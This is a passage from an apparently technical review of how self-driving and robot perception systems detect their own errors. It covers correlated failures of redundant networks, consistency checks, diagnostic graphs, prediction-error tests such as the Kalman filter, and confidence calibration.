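P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Suppose that each misses one person in 10,000. With independent errors, both would miss the same person once in 100 million. A correlation of only 0.01, far below what they measured between normally trained networks, raises this to about one in a million. If the correlation were 0.58, as it was for the letters, both would miss about one person in 17,000, so the second interpreter would catch fewer than half of the first one's misses. (Nobody knows whether a correlation measured on networks that are wrong 10% of the time would hold for such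 rare errors.)

To claim the full benefit of independence, the designer would have to show that the correlation is no greater than about 1 in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 270 million labelled examples, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the combined system directly, without measuring correlation, would take about 300 million examples with no joint failures. Testing the interpreters separately therefore requires almost as many examples, although reduced testing was one of the main attractions of redundancy.

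Butler and Finelli reached the same view about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that no practical experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates aircraft require, and that the informal arguments for independence are not strong enough to justify assuming it.

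Even a well-tested combination can lose its diversity when someone updates it. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classified internet traffic as normal or as an attack. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test items, it now got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If a car's camera software were retrained, the new errors could include cases in which it had been making up for a weakness in the lidar software. The camera software would then be better on average, but the pair would have a joint failure that it didn't have before. Bloomfield and colleagues did not observe this in a car, but their results don't rule it out.

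## Can a system find a wrong interpretation by checking whether its conclusions agree?

A monitor can be useful just by detecting that something is wrong, whereas a vote has to produce the right answer. If a car's software labels an object a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian a moment later, at least one label is probably wrong, and the car can slow down without knowing which. Looking for such contradictions is called a *consistency check*. The simplest checks compare an output with itself over time. Others compare the outputs of different modules (the separate programs that make up the perception software), or test an output against general knowledge of what can happen on a road.

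### Rules for one output over time

A programmer can write many of these rules in a few lines of code each. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call them *model assertions*. Each is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, where zero means it found no problem and a higher score means a more serious problem. One assertion flags a vehicle that flickers, meaning it vanishes from a video and reappears within a set time. Another flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily, since three vehicles can't occupy the same space. A third, for heart monitors, flags a diagnosis that changes and then changes back within 30 seconds.

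The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen flagged examples by hand for each of six assertions. The model had made a mistake in 88% to 100% of them, depending on the assertion. The lowest figure was for objects that appeared only briefly, where the other alarms came from errors in linking boxes between frames. Some of the mistakes were boxes at about the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence, so a monitor that relied on that confidence would have missed them. These figures don't measure how many mistakes raised no alarm.

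More complicated rules need a precise language such as *temporal logic*, a formal notation for stating what must hold always, at some point or within a time limit. A computer can check such statements. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed a version for perception. One of their rules requires the software to give each new object a class within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a sequence from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, a detector broke this rule by labelling someone a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. If the rule is too strict, a designer can instead require the right class in four frames out of five.

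Other rules concern space. An object may not "teleport" between frames, and every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. A moving car can check these rules even though it never knows the true scene.

The logics that engineers use for ordinary control signals assume a fixed number of signals, so they are a poor fit for a street, where the number of objects changes from frame to frame. *PerceMon* (2021) checks the rules while the system is running, using a logic that handles any number of objects. The tool that Hekmatnejad and colleagues released works on recordings instead.

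A rule that an object's label must not change would have raised an alarm in Tempe at least 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away and could still have stopped. But the rule only works if the software treats successive detections as one object. A tracker that started a new track every time the label changed would never trigger the alarm. The rule can also raise a false alarm, since a cyclist who gets off and walks does become a pedestrian. It also needs frequent data, and Kang and colleagues could not use their flicker check on driving data sampled only twice a second.

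### Comparing two modules

Checking a detector's consistency over time misses a mistake it makes in every frame, but comparing its output with another source can reveal it. Kang and colleagues projected a lidar-based detector's 3D boxes onto the camera image and checked whether the camera-based detector had found something in the same place. Of the 50 alarms they examined, 49 involved a real mistake.

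Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tried a similar check on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. They stuck a poster of a car on a box and put the box in the ID.3's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model detected a few points and gave them no vehicle class. When the box entered a zone around the ID.3 that grows with its speed and braking distance, the monitor raised an alarm and the ID.3 made an emergency stop. Limiting the check to this zone avoids alarms about disagreements that don't matter, such as those over distant objects.

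When two models disagree, there is no majority, so the car could do little but stop. The full design has more models, drops any that disagree with the rest, and can switch to simple geometric rules that use no machine learning. A second monitor looks for unfamiliar scenes instead of checking for agreement. The parking-lot tests were demonstrations without error rates and did not include the switch to the geometric rules.

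### Working out which module is wrong

If there are more modules, the pattern of agreements and disagreements can show where the error is. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed the most complete method for this. They describe perception software in terms of:

- *Modules*, such as a lidar-based obstacle detector, and the *outputs* they produce, such as a list of obstacles.
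- *Failure modes*, the specific ways in which a module or an output can go wrong. A list of obstacles may omit a cyclist, put the cyclist in the wrong place or give the cyclist the wrong label. Each failure mode is either active or inactive at a given moment.
- *Tests*, each of which covers a few failure modes and either passes or fails. Some compare two outputs. Others check one output alone, for instance whether the car's calculated movement is physically possible.

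A *diagnostic graph* is a network that connects each test to the failure modes it covers. It can also include prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module must have failed if its output is wrong. The monitor can't observe the failure modes directly, so it has to infer them from the test results.

Suppose the lidar and the radar detect a cyclist ahead but the camera-based detector doesn't. The lidar–camera and radar–camera tests fail, and the lidar–radar test passes. Assume that a test always fails when exactly one of the two outputs it compares is wrong, but may pass or fail when both are. The table shows which combinations of faults could have produced these results.

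| Wrong outputs | Lidar–camera | Radar–camera | Lidar–radar | Fits the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail | No |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail | No |
| Lidar and radar | Fail | Fail | Either | Yes |
| Lidar and camera | Either | Fail | Fail | No |
| Radar and camera | Fail | Either | Fail | No |
| All three | Either | Either | Either | Yes |

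Three explanations fit, and the method chooses the one with the fewest faults, which is that the camera output is wrong. For a larger system, a computer can find this answer by solving an optimisation problem. Let L, C and R be 1 if the lidar, camera or radar output is wrong, and 0 if it is right. The computer then has to make L + C + R as small as possible, subject to two conditions:

- L + C ≥ 1, because the lidar–camera test failed.
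- R + C ≥ 1, because the radar–camera test failed.

Setting C to 1 satisfies both conditions with a single fault. This version ignores tests that pass, which is the safest choice when a test may miss even a single fault.

In this small example, the method gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote and has the same weakness. If each output is wrong 1% of the time and errors are independent, an error in the camera alone is about 99 times more likely than errors in both the lidar and the radar. But if some common cause makes the lidar and the radar fail together 1% of the time, the two explanations are about equally likely. If fog hid an obstacle from both the camera and the lidar, the method would wrongly attribute the error to the radar.

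A second version of the method uses probabilities, because real tests also raise false alarms. Suppose the lidar puts a car 20 metres ahead, the radar 21.5 and the camera 23, and a test fails when two positions differ by 2.5 metres or more. Only the lidar–camera test fails. The search for the fewest faults can't choose between the lidar and the camera, but the probabilistic version can account for how often each is wrong and how often that test gives a false alarm.

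Antonante and colleagues give each test a probability d of detecting an active failure mode and a probability a of a false alarm for an inactive one. The probability that the test passes is then the product of one factor for each failure mode it covers:

- 1 − d if the failure mode is active
- 1 − a if it is inactive

The monitor looks for the most probable set of faults given all the results. With d = 0.9 and a = 0.02, a comparison passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10%, if one of the two outputs is wrong, and 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, if both are. The formula therefore treats two errors as easier to detect than one, but they are harder to detect if the outputs share an error. The framework allows other formulas, but the tests used this one.

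### The limit on how many faults a system can identify

There is a limit to what any such method can work out. It comes from research in the 1960s on computers whose processors test one another, which Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, applied to self-driving cars. To identify up to t faulty units whatever the test results, a system needs at least 2t + 1 units, and at least t others must test each unit. (A third condition concerns how the tests are spread among the units.)

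Four units, two of them faulty, show why 2t units are too few. The healthy units agree with each other and disagree with the faulty pair. The faulty units may also agree with each other and disagree with the healthy pair, so the results would be the same if the roles were reversed. A fifth, healthy unit would break the tie. A majority vote also needs five units to tolerate two faults. Diagnosis needs fewer units than the 3f + 1 required for parts that send conflicting values, because a single outside diagnoser reads all the results.

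The system needs enough tests as well as enough units. Suppose five processors stand in a ring and each tests only the next one. By the first condition, five processors are enough to identify two faults. But if processor 1 is faulty, its test of processor 2 is unreliable, and no other processor tests processor 2. The diagnoser can't tell whether processor 2 is also faulty, so it can identify only one fault in this ring.

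The limit also depends on how reliable the tests are. For the self-driving software in their later experiment, Antonante and colleagues calculated that perfect tests would guarantee correct identification of up to five active failure modes. If a test can pass when everything it covers is wrong, the number falls to three. A wrong output counts as two failure modes, its own and its module's, so this guarantee effectively covers one faulty module at a time. There is no guarantee if a test can miss even a single fault.

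### A test on Baidu's driving software

The later experiment used Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a driving simulator called LGSVL. Its ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys in the road, with variations in weather and time of day. The monitor covered four modules: the lidar, camera and radar detectors, and the fusion program that merges their results. It compared each of the six pairs of modules for three kinds of error (missing or invented obstacles, wrong positions and wrong labels), which made 18 tests. A position counted as wrong if it was off by more than 2.5 metres.

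The test for missing obstacles only compared how many obstacles each module had found in the area both sensors covered. If the lidar missed a cyclist and the camera missed a car, the totals would match and the test would pass. The position test might then fail, because the software would pair the cyclist with the car, but it would report the wrong kind of error.

Antonante and colleagues compared their methods with two simple alternatives. When a test failed, one alternative marked everything the test covered as faulty. The other ranked the modules by reliability, with the radar first and the camera last, and always attributed a disagreement to the lower-ranked module. The table shows how often each method was right about individual failure modes (identification) and about whether there was any fault (detection).

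| Method | Identification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable faults | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best neural network trained on the test results | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Fixed reliability ranking | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Fewest faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Everything a failed test covers | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic method identified faults best, but it beat the fixed ranking by only 0.9 percentage points. The test set had 165 samples with 16 failure modes each, so that lead is about 24 judgements out of 2,640. The method's accuracy is high partly because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. It found only about 67% of the faults present, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real.

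The diagnostic graph was worse at detection because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm, while the simple methods raised an alarm whenever any test failed. Most of the gap was in the scores for modules. For outputs, which matter more to a moving car, the scores were 88.5% and 89.1%. A designer who only wants the car to slow down when something is wrong could therefore use the simple rule, and use the diagnostic graph only to decide which output to disregard.

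An extra scenario tested whether an alarm would come early enough for the car to stop. A deer crossed the road ahead of the car, a scene that wasn't in the training data. The radar detected the deer but the camera-based detector didn't, and this disagreement triggered the first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 metres per second (about 19 mph), the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Ten more runs in various conditions had an average warning of 7.5 seconds and no false alarms. The calculations are also fast enough for a moving car, taking about 0.8 milliseconds for a single moment and a few milliseconds when the graph covers two successive moments.

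### Predicting what each fault would look like

Comparing modules requires redundant modules, which a small robot or spacecraft may not have. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) uses predictions instead of extra sensors. For each fault on a list, the method predicts the results of a set of tests if that fault were present. It then compares the predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault.

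The simulation placed a spacecraft with one camera near an asteroid and covered three faults: a camera spinning too fast, a damaged lens, and a scene too dark or too bright to show much detail. The six tests included checks of the number of recognisable points in the image, the image's sharpness, and the number of points that stayed still between frames.

The method can also choose a manoeuvre that makes the faults easier to tell apart. For example, the spacecraft can turn its camera, because damaged pixels stay in the same place in the image while the view moves. Suppose damage and darkness start out equally probable, and the tests have a 90% chance of finding many stationary points if the cause is damage and a 10% chance if it is darkness. If the tests find them, the probability of damage rises from 50% to 90%.

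Every method, including one that used fixed thresholds, identified severe simulated faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the method that chose its own manoeuvres succeeded with mild faults. Random manoeuvres did not work as well.

A car might use the same idea to recognize a poster of a truck, since a photograph of a truck and a real truck can look alike from one position but not from two. The designers would first have to put "photograph" on the list of hypotheses. The method also assumes that only one fault on the list is present at a time, which may not hold when a wrong interpretation has several causes.

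### Errors that the modules share

All these comparisons fail when modules make the same error, because the modules then agree and pass every test. Antonante and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that report the same wrong label. This is likely to be common, since separately built networks often share errors.

This happened in their deer scenario when, shortly after the first alarm, the deer moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's. The lidar and camera detectors both missed it, so no test failed and the monitor reported no problem while the car kept approaching the deer. The alarm returned only when the radar detected the deer again.

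Comparing conclusions over time can help here. The radar had already detected the deer, and an animal that leaves one sensor's field of view is probably still there. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding such a check to the test. In their main experiment, they tried a simpler version that compared two successive moments. It barely improved the accuracy of identification, from 93.3% to 93.6%, but for the best method it raised the share of reported output faults that were real from about 90% to 97%.

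But a memory of earlier detections helps only if some module was right at some point. If none of them ever detected the deer, they would agree at every moment that the road was empty.

### Checks against common knowledge

General knowledge can expose an error that every module shares and never changes. Suppose all the detectors label a person walking across the road as a vehicle. The labels agree and stay the same, but vehicles don't move sideways at walking pace, so either the label or the measured movement must be wrong.

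Gilpin's MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), builds a monitoring system around this idea. Each subsystem, such as vision, lidar or route planning, has a *reasonableness monitor* that describes the subsystem's output in symbols, checks the description against a store of commonsense facts and rules, and reports whether the output is reasonable and why. If the subsystems conflict, another program, the *explanation synthesizer*, combines the monitors' reasons into a tree of arguments. An engineer can trace this tree to see what supported a decision and what would have changed it.

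The synthesizer considers the reasons behind each claim instead of counting claims as a vote does. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the synthesizer follows a hierarchy of priorities when decisions conflict. In a simulation based on the Uber crash, it found the vision system's output inconsistent, accepted the lidar-based claim that something was crossing the street, and recommended slowing down and veering away. In the real crash, however, most of the changing labels came from lidar data. Gilpin also tested the system on existing driving data with deliberately added mistakes, which may be easier to recognise as absurd than a detector's own mistakes.

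The main advantage of this check is that it can catch errors nobody has seen before. *Explaining Errors in Autonomous Driving* describes how a system can use a model and commonsense knowledge to flag an unreasonable scene that is new to it. A learned detector and a written rule about how vehicles move also have different origins, so they are less likely to share a mistake than two detectors trained on similar data.

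Such rules can also apply to forecasts. Two solid objects can't be in the same place at once, so if the predicted paths of a car and a pedestrian meet at the same moment, either one forecast is wrong or they will collide. Cruise's software had two such forecasts in San Francisco, 1.9 seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but did not account for a collision.

Common knowledge has exceptions, however, and a rule can contain the same mistaken assumption as the software it checks. A rule that vehicles travel in the direction they face would have flagged the pickup in Phoenix, which a truck was towing backwards and at an angle. The warning might have made the autonomous car more cautious, but a system that relied on the rule would have rejected the pickup's actual movement and kept the wrong forecast.

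An error can also be plausible. If the software classifies a van waiting in traffic as parked, its label stays the same, the camera, lidar and radar all show that the van is stationary, and parked vans are common on city streets. None of these checks would detect the error until the van moved off.

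## Can a system find a wrong interpretation by comparing what it expected with what it sees?

The *prediction error* is the difference between what a system's world model led it to expect and what it then observed. A large prediction error is called a *surprise*. For example, if a car's software classifies a van as parked, it predicts that the van will stay put, and it can measure the error when the van pulls away. A system can compute the prediction error even with a single sensor, by comparing each new output with the one it predicted.

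### The error test in a Kalman filter

Engineers have used prediction errors since the 1960s in the *Kalman filter*, a standard method of tracking positions and speeds. The filter keeps an estimate of each quantity and of that estimate's uncertainty. In every cycle, it predicts the next reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and uses the difference to correct the estimate.

Suppose a car's tracker expects the vehicle ahead to be 20 metres away, and the radar then measures 23 metres. Whether 3 metres is a lot depends on how large the errors normally are. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres and the radar 0.8, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 metre. The test divides the error by this figure and squares the result:

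((23 − 20) ÷ 1)² = 9

If the filter's assumptions are correct, the normalized squared error exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, so a value of 9 is above the 99% limit. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the same error would give only 2.25 and raise no alarm. A filter that overestimates its uncertainty will therefore miss real problems.

If the error is below the limit, the filter corrects its estimate as usual by moving it part of the way towards the reading. It moves the estimate further if the sensor is more precise than the prediction. Here it moves the estimate 0.6² ÷ 1² = 36% of the way, so an error of 1 metre would shift it by 36 centimetres.

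At ten readings a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every ten seconds, so a monitor usually has to consider several errors together. The test also detects an error without identifying its cause. The vehicle ahead may have accelerated, the radar may have picked up an echo from something else, or the tracker may have confused two vehicles.

### Testing a label by the movement it predicts

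Even a non-numeric label such as "bicycle" implies how an object is likely to move. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an object that could be a bicycle or a pedestrian. Bicycles generally travel with the traffic and pedestrians tend to cross it, so the object's expected position in the next camera frame depends on the label.

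Suppose the software gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.8 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and the object then moves a step across the road. If such a step has a probability of 0.1 for a bicycle and 0.6 for a pedestrian, Bayes' rule updates the labels as follows:

- Bicycle: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Pedestrian: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- New probability of "bicycle": 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.12) = 0.4

A second crossing step lowers it to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.36) = 0.1. The calculation treats the two steps as independent evidence, which overstates the effect of the second, because a cyclist turning across the road will also make several crossing steps in a row. Still, this method uses an object's history to correct its label, whereas Uber's software in Tempe discarded the history whenever the label changed.

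The update only finds the best label on the list. Suppose the list contains "bicycle" at 0.8 and "vehicle" at 0.2 but not "pedestrian", and a crossing step has a probability of 0.1 for a bicycle and 0.01 for a vehicle. After a pedestrian takes one such step, the probability of "bicycle" rises to 0.08 ÷ 0.082, or about 98%, and the software is almost certain of a wrong label. The 0.082 is the total probability that the software had given to the step. If an object keeps doing things with a low total probability, perhaps no label on the list fits, so a monitor should track this total as well as the winning label.

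### A design that reasons about surprises

Jha, Rushby and Shankar, of the research institute SRI International, propose organising all of a car's perception around prediction errors. Perception software normally works upwards, from images to objects to the world model. In their design, the world model predicts what each sensor's software should report next, and the software sends back the difference between that prediction and what it detects. This is called *predictive processing*, after a theory that human perception works the same way. They expect predictions of detected objects to be more suitable than predictions of raw pixels, because many pixels depend on details that don't matter for driving.

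The design has two levels. The first is fast and uses small errors to update the world model, much as a Kalman filter does. A surprise goes to a slower second level, which has general knowledge and can reason about the cause. It can respond by adjusting the sensors, the model or the vehicle's situation:

| Surprise | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors from one sensor | A brief fault in the sensor or its software | Ignore that sensor for a while |
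| Cameras can't find the lane markings | Fog | Work out the lanes from the movements of nearby cars |
| Cameras keep giving large errors | Low sun | Move into the shade of a nearby lorry |
| Large errors from many sensors | The world did not develop as predicted | Revise the model, or rebuild it from new readings |

The paper's main example is a van on a motorway with a bicycle painted on its back. From a distance, the detector correctly labels it a van. As the car gets closer, the camera resolves the painted bicycle and the label changes to "bicycle". The world model had predicted a van, so the new label counts as a surprise. The second level uses the fact that bicycles are not allowed on this motorway to infer that the object is still a van, and leaves the model unchanged.

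A surprise can also reveal an object that the detector has missed. If an overturned lorry blocks the road and the detector doesn't recognise it, the cars beyond it will still disappear from view. Jha and colleagues point out that this disappearance is a surprise, and refer to a Tesla crash in Taiwan in June 2020. If there were no cars beyond the lorry, the model would have to predict something else that the lorry hides, such as the lane markings.

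The second level is also meant to prevent surprises. If a lorry could be hiding a car, the system adds a low-probability object, called a "ghost", to the world model. The planner then avoids any manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the car were there. Similarly, when there are many brake lights ahead, the system increases the model's uncertainty about what comes next.

Jha and colleagues argue that all this reasoning makes the model more cautious and so can't make it less safe. That is true of ghosts, but less clearly true of the painted van, where the system uses a rule to dismiss a possible cyclist. If a real cyclist had strayed onto the motorway, the same rule would favour the wrong label, and the car might expect the cyclist to keep up with traffic.

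### Experiments on the two-level design

The 2020 paper contains no mathematics and no case study. In a 2022 talk, the same three researchers, Jha, Rushby and Shankar, still listed experimental validation as necessary but noted that Jha's group now had some. Roy, Cobb and colleagues report one such experiment in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*.

Their monitor has two layers. The first checks whether an image produces unusual activity inside the neural network for the label it received. The second predicts each object's label from the labels, sizes and positions of the objects around it, and treats a poor match as a surprise. To test the second layer, they made 106,060 images with familiar objects, such as an elephant, in places where they don't belong.

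The monitor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen misplaced object as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.98 with the context layer and 0.589 when it relied on a network that didn't use the neighbouring labels. The network's ordinary confidence scored 0.043, which is a strange baseline because reversing the ranking would have scored 0.957.

Context raised the share of normal objects that the network labelled correctly from 77% to 98%, but lowered the share for misplaced objects from 69% to 30%. Context helps reveal that a scene is unusual, but it also biases the label towards a more usual object. A car could use a layer that uses context to raise an alarm, but letting that layer overrule the detector would be risky.

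Jha (2025), in *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, reports results from Trinity, a larger system that SRI developed from the same idea. With half of each object hidden, Trinity labelled 93% of objects correctly, compared with 79% for a standard network. Trinity labelled only 31% of bicycles correctly and the standard network 2%, but this barely affected the overall results because bicycles made up about 1% of the objects. Jha also lists failures in reasoning about quantities, space and time, all of which are needed to forecast traffic.

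These tests are encouraging about detecting surprises, but they provide much less evidence that the second level can choose the right response in a moving car, since Roy and colleagues used still images. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby still described perception with this kind of assurance as a longer-term challenge.

### Widening a forecast when a person departs from it

A robot can respond usefully to a surprise without finding its cause. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a method for robots that move among people. The robot assumes that a person is walking to a known goal, and gives each possible step a probability proportional to

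e^(β × Q)

Q is higher for steps that lead more directly to the goal. If β is large, nearly all the probability goes to the best step, and if β is zero, every step is equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model. Researchers traditionally call it the person's rationality, but someone who leaves the direct path may have a good reason the robot doesn't know about, such as coffee on the floor. The robot updates β with Bayes' rule after each step it observes.

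Suppose the robot considers just two values of β. With the high value, it gives 90% to a step towards the goal, 4% to a step left, 4% to a step right and 2% to a step back. With the low value, it gives each of them 25%. It starts by giving the high value a probability of 0.9. If the person then steps left, this falls to (0.9 × 0.04) ÷ (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.59, and a second step left lowers it to 0.19. The forecast for the next step changes accordingly:

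| Next step | Forecast at the start | Forecast after two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 84% | 37% |
| Left | 6% | 21% |
| Right | 6% | 21% |
| Back | 4% | 21% |

The robot now keeps its distance on every side. It has detected only that its model is predicting badly, not that the person is heading left. If the person turns back towards the goal, two steps in that direction raise the probability of the high value back to about 0.75. The full method uses around ten values of β and gradually gives less weight to old observations. It can also update the probabilities of several known goals at the same time.

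Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter drone flew through the same room. They compared the method with two robots whose β was fixed, one at high confidence (β = 10) and one at low confidence (β = 0.05).

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots performed about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot kept a greater distance than either of the others and also finished sooner.
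- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot finished several seconds sooner.

Surprisingly, the doubtful robot came closer to people at the spill than the adaptive one did. This may be because a forecast spread over the whole room gives each spot a low probability. The planner accepted any path whose estimated collision probability stayed below 1%, so a very wide forecast could make a risky path look acceptable.

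The team also flew a real quadcopter around a walking person. But a motion-capture system measured people's positions very accurately throughout, so the experiments tested the method against bad forecasts but not bad perception. The method also assumes that people don't react to the robot.

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the approach to several robots and people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier demonstrations were limited to slow robots and at most two people because the calculations took too long. Their faster version can update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. With five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, it made 11 updates a second while a robot moved among them at an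 average of 0.7 metres per second.

At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone who was standing still. That may be reasonable indoors, but a car using the same rule could be unprepared for a pedestrian who was standing at the kerb and then ran into the road. They also saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and how people moved. The model didn't include people changing course in response to the robot, which they often did.

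### Errors that cause no surprise

Jha and colleagues identify the main weakness of relying on prediction errors, using the example of a system that cannot detect red cars. Its sensors detect no red cars, so its world model contains none and predicts none. The next readings match the prediction, so the error stays at zero until the vehicle hits a red car.

A small prediction error supports an interpretation only if a wrong interpretation would probably have produced a larger error. It may not if the detector places every object 10 feet too far to the left, or always misreads a stop sign as something else.

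A sensor that doesn't depend on colour can help. Roy and colleagues suggest using a world model built from camera data to predict what a proximity sensor should detect. If the model shows an empty road and the sensor detects an object there, the red car missing from the model does cause a surprise. This works only if the second sensor and its software don't have the same blindness, a condition that also applies to comparisons between modules.

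Jha and colleagues propose looking for persistent errors like these before release. Developers would feed simulated scenes to the perception software and compare the world model it produces with the original scene. Jha and colleagues think a few million simulated miles could give reasonable assurance, far fewer than a search for rare accidents would take, because persistent errors show up repeatedly. But this works only if the simulator includes the things the software can't detect. Any simulated city will have red cars, but developers may not think to add a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

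### Surprises that come too late

A system can't detect a prediction error until the predicted moment has passed. It can shorten the wait by checking the first part of a longer forecast, but one deviation may be chance, and checking for more takes time.

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method to detect a lasting rise in forecast errors. Each error adds to a running score if it is more typical of abnormal conditions than of normal ones, and subtracts from it otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 5 and each bad forecast adds 2, the third bad forecast in a row triggers the alarm. In one illustrative run on recorded traffic, three versions of the method raised the alarm 3, 5 and 8 samples after conditions changed. At two samples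 a second, that would be a delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 to 56 metres.

The right threshold also changes during a drive. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found in several public datasets that forecast errors fall into distinct groups, or modes, and that the active mode shifts over time. An error that is normal in one mode may be a sign of trouble in another, so the proposed monitor estimates the current mode and adjusts its threshold. However, such a monitor could mistake a lasting fault for a mode in which large errors are normal.

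Slow reasoning is even less useful when something appears directly in front of the car. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, propose a similar two-level design and conclude that in such cases the fast level has to be cautious on its own. Suppose the fast level gives a person walking a bicycle probabilities of 55% for "cyclist", 40% for "pedestrian" and 5% for "car". The most likely label, "cyclist", would be wrong. Salay and Czarnecki would instead pass on both "cyclist" and "pedestrian", which together have a probability of 95%, and have the car choose an action that is safe for either. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the chosen action is safe at least 95% of the time, but sometimes no action is safe for every remaining label.

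### Did the world change or did the system make an error?

An unexpected reading may not mean there was an error. When a waiting pedestrian steps into the road, the car's earlier interpretation and its new readings may both have been right. In that case, the car has to update its model rather than disregard a sensor.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) treat high surprise as a likely sign of noise. They measure surprise by how far each new set of observations shifts the world model's estimate of the scene. When the shift is unusually large, their method uses only the group of sensors that causes the smallest shift. In a driving simulator, this preserved much of the software's performance when noise, glare and delays affected up to five sensors, though at least one sensor always remained unaffected.

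Choosing the least surprising sensor could be dangerous when the surprising one is right. In the simulated deer crossing that Antonante and colleagues studied, the radar detected the deer but the camera-based detector didn't. If the world model had predicted an empty road, the system would have used the camera's output and ignored the radar's. Jha and colleagues' rule of treating a large error from a single sensor as a brief fault has the same weakness.

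A monitor can sometimes narrow down the cause by measuring more than one kind of mismatch. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, did this with a robotic crane that people operated by hand. One part of their software estimates properties of the crane, such as the strength of its motors, from its recent movements. Another predicts the crane's next position and divides the prediction error by the expected spread, much like the Kalman test. A weak motor changes the estimated properties, while a blow to the load mainly affects the scaled error.

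They tested it on 240 runs, of which 80 were normal, 40 included a collision and 120 had a weakened or stopped motor. When the software had only cameras, it detected problems 26% better than the best alternative. When a motor was weakened within the range the software had trained on, it also correctly identified which of the three motors was affected in 88% of cases.

But the team had excluded every run in which the cameras lost sight of the crane or its markers, because it wanted to test whether the software could detect faults in the crane, not in perception. Every real mismatch between prediction and observation therefore came from a change in the world. The results show that the software can use prediction errors to distinguish a weak motor from a collision, but they don't show whether it could distinguish either one from a mistake of its own.

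## Can a system tell in advance that an interpretation or forecast is unreliable?

An unexpected observation can show that a forecast was wrong, but only after the predicted moment has passed. With an earlier warning, a car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb could slow down before the pedestrian moved. The warning might come from the software's confidence in its own output, a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is, or a separate program trained on past errors.

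### Stated confidence

Most detection and forecasting software outputs a confidence with each answer, so the simplest warning is a low confidence. This is useful only if the confidence matches how often the software is right. To check this match, called calibration, developers run the software on labelled recordings, group its outputs by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. Suppose the software assigned a confidence of about 95% to 800 outputs, of which 720 (90%) were right, and about 60% to another 200, of which 130 (65%) were right. It is overconfident by about 5 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by about 5 in the second.

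Developers can correct some miscalibration after training. A common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If the raw scores are 4 for "cyclist" and 1 for "pedestrian", the usual conversion gives "cyclist" a probability of e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹), or 95%. Dividing both scores by 2 before the conversion lowers this to 82%. "Cyclist" remains the most likely label, so the correction can't fix a wrong label, though it can make the car more careful.

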